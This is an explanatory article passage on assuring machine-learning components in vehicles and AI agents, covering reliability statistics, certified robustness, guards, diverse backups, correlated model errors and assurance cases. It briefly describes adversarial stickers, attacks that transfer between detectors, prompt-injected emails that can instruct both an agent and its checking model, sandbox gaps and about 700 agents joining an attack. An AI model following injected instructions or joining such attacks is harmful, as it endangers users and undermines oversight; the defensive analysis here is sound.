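Bloomfield and Rushby report two criticisms by Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles. One is of bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts bootstrapping when there is justified prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and their version starts from such confidence. Without it, the earlier reasoning implies that a system with 10,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of surviving another 10,000, but only about a one in 11 chance of surviving another 100,000.

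Koopman also points out that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this too but consider it ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers it. That is a reasonable answer for buyers who know they are early, but it is less convincing for pedestrians, who share the extra risk without having chosen it. A regulator would have to decide what risk is tolerable for them as well.

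Bootstrapping assumes that the future will resemble the past. A car company that retrains its network every month keeps changing the system whose record it wants to use. The miles that the old version drove without failure support the new one only if someone can show that the update made nothing worse. This is hard to show because retraining also affects the network's answers to other images.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

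The methods so far treat a system as a black box that succeeds or fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, look at where a neural network fails. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they weight results by how common each kind of input is, but they use much smaller regions, which they call cells. The method has four steps:

1. Measure how close together two inputs with different correct labels can be, and make the cells smaller than that. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
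2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by treating every recorded input as a small hill of probability and adding the hills together.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

Some cells contain recorded inputs with different labels, so the researchers cautiously assume that the network gets everything in them wrong. Many other cells contain no recorded inputs, so the researchers have the network label random points in them and treat its most common answer as correct.

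They tried the method on points in a square, using a challenge set by Siemens and two invented datasets, and then on two standard image collections:

| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
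| Small photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens case, which has 62,500 cells, the weighted rate is higher than the unweighted one because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. For the digits, weighting cuts the estimate by about two thirds. Neither the test error nor the unweighted average provides this information.

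Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages for the points as a sign that these networks are robust, but the averages may instead understate the error. The method assumes that the recorded data are a random sample from operation. If so, the test error already estimates the misclassification rate in use, and for the sparse points it is almost ten times the weighted figure. One possible cause of this gap is the rule for empty cells, which counts a network as correct wherever it is consistently wrong.

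The reported confidence bound also looks too tight. For the Siemens case, the paper estimates 0.4891 percent, with an upper bound of 0.4899 percent. That bound matches the paper's formula only if the figure it lists as a variance is a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88 percent.

The full method is impossible in high dimensions because there are too many cells. Splitting each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into "light" and "dark" already gives about 10^236 cells. The researchers therefore used a second network to compress the digits to 8 numbers and the photographs to 16, and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. They give no confidence bounds for either case.

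*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* replaces the most probable cells with a random sample, which makes it possible to estimate some of the uncertainty. It applies this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The estimates stabilised as the sample grew, which shows that the calculation is feasible, but not that the compressed images represent the vehicle's surroundings correctly. The paper lists several open problems, including how to learn the operational profile from sparse data and how to find the right label for unlabelled inputs.

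### When someone chooses the inputs

All these estimates assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the network fail and feeds them to it.

Suppose a network fails on one ordinary input in a million. If one demand in 10,000 is an attack, and half of the attacks succeed, the failure rate is

0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. The original tests may have been perfect, but they measured a different mixture of inputs. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

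| Share of demands that are attacks | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.05 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51 |
| 1 in 100 | about 5,000 |

If one in 10,000 demands is an attack, halving the network's ordinary failure rate would reduce total failures only from 51 to 50.5 per million demands, while halving the attacks' success rate would reduce them to 26. Training the network to be more accurate would therefore do little to reduce failures unless it also made attacks harder.

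A low failure rate doesn't prevent an attacker from finding an input that makes the network fail, especially if they can practise on a stolen copy. They can then present that input as often as they like.

This also affects how people should measure robustness. An average-case measure gives the share of inputs near an image that the network gets wrong. A worst-case measure shows whether any such input exists. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* favors the average-case measure, because every application accepts some risk and hardly any network gets every nearby input right. This makes sense for rain and camera noise. But if one variation in a billion fools the network, an attacker may be able to calculate it in seconds, even though random noise will almost never produce it.

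### Guarantees within a distance

A worst-case guarantee, often called certified robustness, has the form

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

In words, no input within distance ε of *x* changes the network's answer. The advantage is that we don't need to know how often attacks occur or how sophisticated they are, as long as they stay within that distance.

For a single unit, the proof is easy. In the earlier example of a unit that adds up 10,000 weighted pixel values, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 can move the total by at most 2. If the total is more than 2 above the threshold, no such attack can push it below.

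A whole network is harder to verify because its units interact. In many networks, a unit outputs zero if its sum is negative and passes the sum on if it is positive. If the permitted changes could make the sum either negative or positive, an exact proof may have to consider both cases. Thirty such units give about a billion combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Solvers can skip many of them, but *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* names the size of the network and of its inputs as the main limit on exact methods. A faster approach calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. These ranges tend to become too wide, so the method can fail to prove a guarantee that is true.

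Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size, because it only has to run the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *q* (more than one half) under noise of strength σ, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and distance is the ordinary geometric one. With σ = 0.25 and *q* = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The 3/*p* rule applies here too. About 300 noisy copies that all produce the same answer support a *q* of 0.99 at 95 percent confidence.

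This distance is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one value in one pixel from 0 to 1 is already a distance of 1. Suppose a road sign fills 1 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and stickers cover 19 percent of the sign, as in the test with the 35 mph sign. If the stickers change every colour value they cover by 0.5, the distance is about 8.5, roughly fifteen times the guaranteed distance. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but hide more of the picture.

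A guarantee of this kind also doesn't show that the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a network that answers "dogs" to every image, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

Where a guarantee applies, it limits the attack's success rate in the earlier example. If the network is both correct and certified on 80 percent of images, attacks within the certified distance can succeed on at most 20 percent, and total failures fall from 51 to about 21 in a million. But this assumes attackers receive images at random. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real attackers can usually choose their images, and they would choose from the other 20 percent.

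Training a network to resist attacks can make it worse at its ordinary task. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, training on hostile examples raised the test error on small photographs from 8.5 to 16.3 percent, although it slightly lowered the error on handwritten digits. For the wheeled robot, a standard object-detection score fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. The paper warns that a loss this large may reduce reliability overall. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are, and the guarantee was supposed to remove the need to know that.

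Distance is even less useful for prompt injection. An attacker who emails a company's agent writes the whole text, so there is no original that the attack has to resemble.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

Another approach is to measure how hard a system is to break. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, noticed that official security ratings of the time described a system's safeguards rather than how well it resisted attacks in use. They wanted a measure like the failure rates reliability engineers already had.

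The main difficulty for Littlewood and colleagues was finding a replacement for time in measuring security. Reliability engineers can count failures per hour because a system in use is always exposed to accidental faults. But a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a breach, and an attacker may spend months studying a copy before touching the real one. A bribe takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size instead. They therefore proposed measuring effort, which could include an attacker's money, time, skill and experience. Security could then be measured as the mean effort to the next breach, or as the probability that the system resists an attack of a given effort.

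Suppose attackers need 100 hours of work on average for each breach, and each hour has the same chance of success. The system then has an 82 percent chance of resisting a 20-hour attack. This figure describes the system, and its owner could compare it with the same figure for a rival product. But the owner probably also wants to know how many breaches to expect next year, which depends on how much time attackers spend on the system. The expected rate is one breach every two years if they spend 50 hours a year, and 50 breaches a year if they spend 5,000.

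Littlewood and colleagues recognised that the yearly figure requires knowing how effort varies over time. They left this out, partly because it is hard to find out and depends on the application. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, then reported two experiments on measuring the effort and reward of attacks.

An attacker's chance of success per hour of effort is less likely to be constant against neural networks. Designing a sticker that fools a detector may take weeks, but printing another copy takes a minute, and publishing the design reduces the effort for everyone else. It is also unclear what an hour of effort means for software agents. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to spend time directing them. Computing cost may be a better unit for agents, but a figure in dollars would go out of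 date as computing becomes cheaper and agents become more capable.

Even past attacks are hard to count. A successful attacker may leave no trace, and a company may mistake a hostile input for an ordinary error. A clean record could mean that the system resists attacks, that nobody has attacked it, or that nobody has noticed the attacks.

Unlike the weather, attackers also respond to defences. Suppose a new defence cuts the success rate in the earlier example from 50 to 5 percent. If attacks remain at one in 10,000 demands, total failures fall from 51 to 6 per million demands. If attackers lose little by failing, they may try ten times as often, which brings the total back to about 51. If they give up, it falls to 1. They may also switch to a method that the defence doesn't cover. Data collected before the defence was in place can't show how attackers will respond.

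The same problem affects bootstrapping. Someone who wants money or attention has little to gain from attacking ten experimental taxis, so they may run for years without an attack. A fleet of a million is a much better target, and one working attack may succeed against every car that uses the same network. The clean record that justified each expansion would come from a period when hardly anyone had a reason to attack.

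## Building a system that trusts its network less

If tests can't show that a pedestrian detector is reliable enough, its builders can keep working on it until the evidence improves. They can also change the rest of the car so that a missed pedestrian is less likely to end in a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these as two perspectives on how to justify relying on a system that contains a neural network.

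### Two perspectives

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish two perspectives on assurance. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the network itself by choosing the training data carefully, testing the result, fine-tuning it and building safeguards into it. Under the dependability perspective, they place little or no trust in the network and surround it with guards, backups of a different design and further layers of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the two aims "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argue firmly for safe use.

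Their main reason is that nobody understands a large network well enough to make up for the limits of testing. Engineers faced a similar problem when they put purchased software of unknown quality into critical systems, and handled it in much the same way.

Another reason is that correcting the failures developers find may hardly reduce a network's failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman. Suppose networks A and B each fail once in a million demands. A has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands, while B has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, A's developers will have seen practically all its faults and can correct them. B's developers will have seen only about 1 percent of its faults, so correcting those hardly changes the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models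 to behave like B, with minor failures becoming rarer but serious ones persisting.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the trustworthiness perspective, but there are good arguments for it. A better network can detect a pedestrian earlier, when gentle braking is enough, whereas a simple guard may act only at the last moment. Some tasks also have no simple check. For example, nobody can write a short program that decides whether a summary of a medical record is misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that sound statistical testing may provide enough confidence where failures do little harm.

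They therefore place real designs on a spectrum by how much credit the builders claim for the network. Suppose a car may miss at most one in a million of the pedestrians in its path. Builders who claim no credit for the network need a guard that meets this target alone. If they can show that the network misses at most one in 100, a guard that misses at most one in 10,000 is enough, provided the two fail independently. By the 3/*p* rule, the network would need about 300 tests without a miss and the guard about 30,000, while a network without a guard would need 3 million.

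### A guarded brake, step by step

In a guarded car, the network and the planning software propose an action, a simpler component checks the proposal, and a fallback acts if the check fails. The checker compares each proposal with a safe envelope, which is the set of situations from which the car can still stop in time. For a stationary object ahead, the smallest safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

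where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration and *m* a margin. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, *d* is about 20 metres. Suppose the checker repeats this calculation ten times a second, using distances from a radar.

1. The network classifies an object 24 metres ahead as an empty cardboard box, and the planner proposes driving over it.
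2. The checker doesn't use that label. Driving on for a tenth of a second would leave 22.6 metres, so it lets the command through. The next command would leave 21.2 metres, and it lets that through too.
3. A third command would leave only 19.8 metres, so the checker blocks it.
4. The fallback brakes hard. The car needs about 18 metres to stop and has 21.2, so it stops about 3 metres short.

The guard's emergency stop saves a life if the object is a crouching child, but is unnecessary if it is a box. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, use the cardboard box to argue for another layer. A separate AI system could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early, so the emergency brake is rarely needed. Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown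 system stops it if it exceeds them.

SMIRK does the opposite and brakes only if its network confirms a pedestrian, so in this example it would stop for neither the box nor the child.

In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a guard is a form of fault tolerance. Like the hand-made safety function for O'Brien and colleagues' robot, it leaves the network's weights unchanged. But it also depends on the other three means of achieving dependability. Its builders prevent faults by keeping the guard simple, and remove faults by analysing and testing it, which is much easier for a one-line formula than for millions of weights. They also have to forecast how often the network will need the guard. A guard that fails once in 10,000 calls may be good enough for one call a year, but with 1,000 calls a day across a fleet it would fail about every ten days. Improving the network is therefore still worthwhile,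 because a better network needs the guard less often.

BMW has put such a design on the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In the paper's simplified account, a "comfort channel" drives the car. Three other channels, based on radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. The car brakes if at least two detect that it isn't, so one faulty channel can't cause an emergency stop or prevent one.

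### Can the guard see the road?

A checker can only be as good as its information. If it gets its picture of the road from the same network as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this weakness in several published safety systems for driverless cars, which check the car's actions but not its perception. To catch the network's mistakes, a checker may need a network of its own.

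Some guards need little information. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever its AI proposes. A company can block its email agent from writing to outside addresses using a program that doesn't interpret the emails. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic. Even simple guards can have gaps, as OpenAI's sandboxes did.

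A car in ordinary traffic needs more than a fence. A radar-based emergency brake is one option, but collisions with something straight ahead are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Even if the exact category hardly matters at the last second, because the only useful responses are braking and swerving, the guard still has to detect the danger, and it may not do so dependably. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in tests by the motorists' association AAA, existing emergency brakes were no help against sideways collisions at junctions. The cars that hit the dummy in reflective strips in the IIHS tests were also relying on emergency brakes.

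A more promising reply is to limit what each guard has to handle. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing it into much smaller "micro-ODDs". For example, they think strong assurance is feasible for an emergency brake that deals with forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A car could carry several guards and a selector that activates the right one. The selector may need machine learning, but telling a highway from a city street is easier than recognising everything on the road.

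Builders can also drop a function. In an example by Werling and colleagues, engineers calculate the highest acceptable failure rate for automatic lane changes, decide that their sensors probably can't meet it, and leave lane changes out. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product in this way usually reduces risk more than anything else.

A narrow domain is weakest at its boundary. A freeway with a closed lane still looks much like any other freeway, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into such closures. If the selector doesn't detect that conditions have changed, the car relies on a guard that nobody tested under the new conditions.

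Where a guard does need a network, the network's task can be simpler. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and predict where each will go, while a guard could just detect that something is there and keep a generous distance. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a guard can provide modest assurance at best, and much of that depends on whether it fails at different times from the main system.

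### Backups that fail together

Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car hits someone only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both channels miss once in a million encounters. If the second channel also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, both miss once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. These shared misses are common-mode failures, in which several components fail together in the same way.

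Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If both error rates are 0.001 and the correlation is only 0.1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.0001, so nearly all the joint failures come from the correlation.

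This can happen even when the channels share no component, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose each channel detects every pedestrian in clear weather but misses one in ten in fog, and one encounter in 100 happens in fog. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100 there, or one in 10,000 overall.

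Engineers want to assume that failures are independent because this greatly reduces testing. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, two of which must detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate failure rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the system fails in about 11 of every million encounters. Black-box testing would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the assumption cuts the number of tests by 99 percent.

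If some condition also blinds two of the sensors once in 10,000 encounters, the failure rate rises to about 111 in a million, but 1,000 tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including that condition. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis and examine dependence separately. The same problem affects the earlier saving from a guard that misses one in 10,000. Unless we can assume independence, the guard's 30,000 tests have to use pedestrians the network has missed, and finding that many takes about 3 million encounters when the network misses one in 100.

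Different sensors can also be affected by the same problem later in processing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of calibration faults, which shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears to be working normally. Software that delays or freezes sensor data before the car combines it can have a similar effect.

### How much do networks' errors overlap?

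Doran and Reif's *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports an early experiment in which pairs of networks read 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the system accepted an answer only if both networks agreed. Two identical copies would always agree unless the hardware failed, so comparing them can catch a flipped bit but not a mistake in training. Doran and Reif therefore paired networks that stored their numbers at different precision. One misread 42 images and the other 39, and they gave the same wrong answer on 24. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to coincide on fewer than one image.

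The pair was still safer than either network alone, but the two disagreed on 30 images. Pairing the first network with one of a quite different structure left only 19 shared mistakes but produced 158 disagreements, each of which a car would have to handle sensibly.

More recent detectors show the same pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested networks on images from simulated driving. One detector alone was wrong on 19.4 percent of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. It and four other detectors were all wrong on 4.4 percent. If five detectors each erred independently on 20 percent of objects, all five would be wrong on only 0.03 percent. Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for the best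 pair.

Feeding one detector from five cameras spaced over 1.2 metres left 9.7 percent shared errors, so it helped less than using five detectors. These figures also overstate what a car could achieve, because an object counts as covered if any detector is right about it, and the car still has to find out which one. All five detectors were right together on only 62.8 percent of objects.

Language models that check one another have the same weakness. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two copies of one model worked on tasks in sequence, and both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where either did. Some of this overlap may come from the first copy handing bad work to the second. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, so the shared model was part of the cause. Using a different model from another company did not clearly reduce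 it further.

Gorbett and colleagues also found limited benefits from mixing model families. They used two methods to read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly with the second method. Accuracy mattered as well as diversity, so a checker that differs more but is less accurate may be no improvement.

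Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even across companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random.

Adding more models doesn't remove the overlap in their failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. No vote among the models could have produced a correct answer to those problems. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted a rate of about 2.1 percent, so measuring pairs can seriously understate how often a whole group fails. With only 17 such problems, the exact rate is uncertain.

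When several models review an action, giving them separate evidence may matter more than using different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which an action needs approval from two of three reviewers. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 97.3 percent of the time, and changing the models reduced this only to 96.8 percent. Giving them separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7 percent. The simulation shows why three reviewers who share a source can provide no more protection than one, but the reviewers' behavior was programmed, so these percentages don't estimate how real models would perform.

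### Attacks that work on both channels

An attack transfers if an input designed to fool one model also fools another. This can happen because models trained on similar data for the same task often rely on similar patterns. If two detectors recognise a stop sign largely by its red border, stickers that hide the border may fool both. An attacker can also test designs on several models and keep only those that fool all of them.

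Because attacks can transfer from one channel to the other, channels that fail independently in ordinary traffic can still fail together when someone chooses the input. This makes a clean record of independent failures much less reassuring. Suppose the two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 independently, so that both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks fool the first channel, and 40 percent of those also fool the second, then attacks alone cause both channels to fail 20 times in a million encounters.

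How often an attack on one system also works on another depends on the systems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on universal patterns that they say can disrupt any image classifier. That claim seems too strong for real cars, because the stickers rarely worked in Wang and colleagues' car park tests.

A backup with a different kind of sensor is a better defence than a second camera network. Radar doesn't respond to a printed pattern, so the attacker needs another method to fool it. For a language model, the equivalent is a checker that never reads the untrusted text, such as a fixed list of permitted addresses, which nothing in an email can change. If a second model reads the same malicious email to decide whether the first may act on it, the email can contain instructions for both.

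Diverse backups can still help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them but don't multiply the channels' failure rates as if the channels were independent. In their preferred designs, a diverse AI system only has to reduce how often the car needs its simpler, well-understood emergency brake.

### When every part works

Guards and backups mainly protect against components that fail. Harm can also arise from interactions between components that all meet their specifications, as it did with the Mars lander. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" because he thought complex, tightly connected systems would inevitably produce them.

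A guard can create a new interaction of this kind. Suppose a planner correctly calculates that the car can safely pass a parked van by changing lanes 18 metres behind it. The guard correctly detects an object closer than 20 metres and triggers the emergency brake, and the driver behind runs into the car. The planner, the guard and the brakes have all met their specifications, so a separate team that tested only the guard would have found nothing wrong.

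Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing the layers together. The planner could treat 20 metres as a limit and change lanes earlier, even when a later change would be safe without the guard. But this requires the engineers to foresee the interaction, and some interactions involve people outside the car. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A guard that only prevents collisions would not detect that the taxi was blocking a fire engine.

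People acting as the fallback can also misunderstand a system that gives them correct information. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault. They shut it down, although it was working and several instruments correctly pointed to the left one. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth.

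To find such hazards in advance, engineers have to examine the people and organisations around a system as well as its parts. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, does this by looking for both unsafe interactions and broken components. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

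No such analysis can be complete, so Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend monitoring for early signs of trouble. If a car is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians, its operator can count how often it comes closer, even when nobody is hurt. Frequent breaches by one car may mean a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does it, there may be a flaw in the design or in the argument that it was safe.

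## Arguing for safety and security together

A car that brakes whenever it detects a possible obstacle is safer in ordinary traffic, but anyone who can fake a radar echo may be able to trigger the emergency brake without touching the car. So although a security breach can become a safety failure, improving either safety or security sometimes worsens the other.

### Where safety and security conflict

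The University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* describes this problem for an experimental autonomous vehicle. An attacker who feeds the vehicle false data could trigger its emergency brake when stopping is dangerous, such as in the middle of a junction. On an empty road the same attack would hurt nobody, but repeating it would keep the car from going anywhere, which security engineers call a denial of service.

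A remote stop command raises the same conflict. If a car obeys every stop command, anyone who can imitate the fleet's operator can stop it. If it checks a digital signature first, it will occasionally refuse a genuine command, such as when a certificate has expired. Suppose the check blocks all forged commands but also one genuine command in 1,000. If a refused stop does as much harm as a needless one, the check is worthwhile when there is more than one forged command per 1,000 genuine ones. If a refused stop does 50 times as much harm, the check is worthwhile only when there are more than 50 forged commands per 1,000 genuine ones. Safety engineers can estimate the harm, but the number of forgeries depends on the attackers.

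Security updates can undermine safety evidence. Suppose a carmaker has tested its pedestrian detector on 3,000 encounters without a miss, then learns that a certain sticker makes the detector miss people. Retraining the network on pictures of the sticker may fix this, but the 3,000 tests were of the old network. If the carmaker installs the retrained network immediately, it has little evidence that it still detects ordinary pedestrians. If it repeats the tests first, its cars remain vulnerable until they are finished. It might limit both risks by lowering the cars' top speed until the tests are complete. An update that changes only the radio software is easier to justify, because the carmaker can show that the network's weights have not changed.

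Published safety evidence can also help attackers. The documents for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, reveal the detector's confidence threshold and which checks follow a detection. Researchers need these details to judge the system, but an attacker could use them to plan an attack. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) calls for developers of autonomous systems to share data on algorithms, training and incidents in enough detail for independent analysis. An earlier paper Bloomfield co-wrote, *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), warns that product details, and even information about a project's management and software tools, can make an attack easier.

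One compromise is to show the evidence to an independent reviewer and publish only the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the drawback. The AI company Anthropic let METR see confidential data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was worried that the information could help other AI developers move faster, rather than that it could help someone attack a product. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to rely on its judgement about the evidence they can't see.

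### An assurance case for the brake

Engineers who have to defend such trade-offs can write an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, secure or otherwise dependable. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that a safety case applies to a particular context of use, so a case for a car on a motorway doesn't cover the same car in a city. Military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power require explicit safety cases.

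In the version that Bloomfield and colleagues used in 2019, a case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. "The brake is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support, so the authors of a case begin by making it precise. For a car with a pedestrian detector, the top claim could be:

*In daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the car hits at most two in 1,000 of the pedestrians who enter its path with enough room for it to stop.*

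Four smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Security assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tested detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 random encounters without a miss | Nobody chooses the inputs or has falsified the results |
| After a detection, the car fails to stop in time at most once in 1,000 | 3,000 track tests without a failure | Nobody can send false commands to the brakes |
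| The car on the road has the tested network and software | a signature check at every start | Only the maker has the signing key |
| All this stays true | incident reports, inspections, new tests after updates | The maker learns of new attacks in time to respond |

The top claim follows from these claims. The car can hit a pedestrian it had room to avoid only if it fails to detect the pedestrian, or detects them and fails to stop. The probability of such a collision is therefore at most 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or two in 1,000. This limit holds even if the two failures are related.

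A reviewer has to judge the evidence in an assurance case differently from the reasoning. In notes on SRI International's website, John Rushby compares an assurance case to a tree with the evidence at its leaves. The reviewer judges whether the evidence gives good reason to believe something about the system, and whether each claim further in follows logically from the ones below it. Even a mathematical proof about the software is only one item of evidence, because other parts of the case must establish that the version in use is the one that was verified.

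Suppose a thief copies the signing key and installs altered weights that make the detector miss every second pedestrian. The 3,000 test results are still correct, but they come from a network the car no longer runs. The car now hits about half of the pedestrians in its path. If the thief alters only one car in 100, the fleet hits about 7 in 1,000 (0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.5), more than three times the limit. A radar-based guard could prevent many of these collisions, but if the same key signs the guard's software, the thief could alter that too.

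If the thief never uses the key, the cars brake as well as before and the top claim may still be true. But a valid signature no longer shows that the software came from the maker, so nobody can justify the claim until the maker replaces the key and checks the cars. The 2004 definition of dependability requires service that people can justifiably trust, so the cars are now less dependable even though nothing about them has changed.

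The assumption that a car runs the tested network can also fail by accident. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found many places where it didn't check the data it received. They warn that it could load weights that are wrong but look plausible. A signature check before loading wouldn't catch this error.

Boeing's 737 MAX relied on an equally weak assumption. According to the notes at SRI International, Boeing originally designed a function to push the nose down only when both the angle of the airflow at the wing and the force of acceleration passed their limits. It later dropped the acceleration condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could activate the function in routine flight. This seems to have happened in both fatal crashes, and as far as Rushby knows, the software met its requirements.

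Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, see this as the usual pattern. They know of no modern aircraft accident that happened because checks missed a mismatch between the system and its safety requirements. The problems came from requirements that didn't address every hazard. A safety case for the brake that leaves out the possibility of a stolen key has the same gap, and more test drives wouldn't reveal it.

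### Security-informed safety

In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed security-informed safety, in which engineers ask how an attacker could affect each claim in a safety case. The hazards stay the same, since a pedestrian can be hit with or without an attack, but considering attacks can change how likely an accident seems.

They tried it on the outline of a case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim, that the device delivers its service properly, now needs a description of the likely attackers and their resources, and a further claim that the device doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems. The claim about the future had covered only non-malicious causes of change, such as worn components. It now also has to cover malicious events and the gradual weakening of protections as attackers improve, which may shorten the device's useful life.

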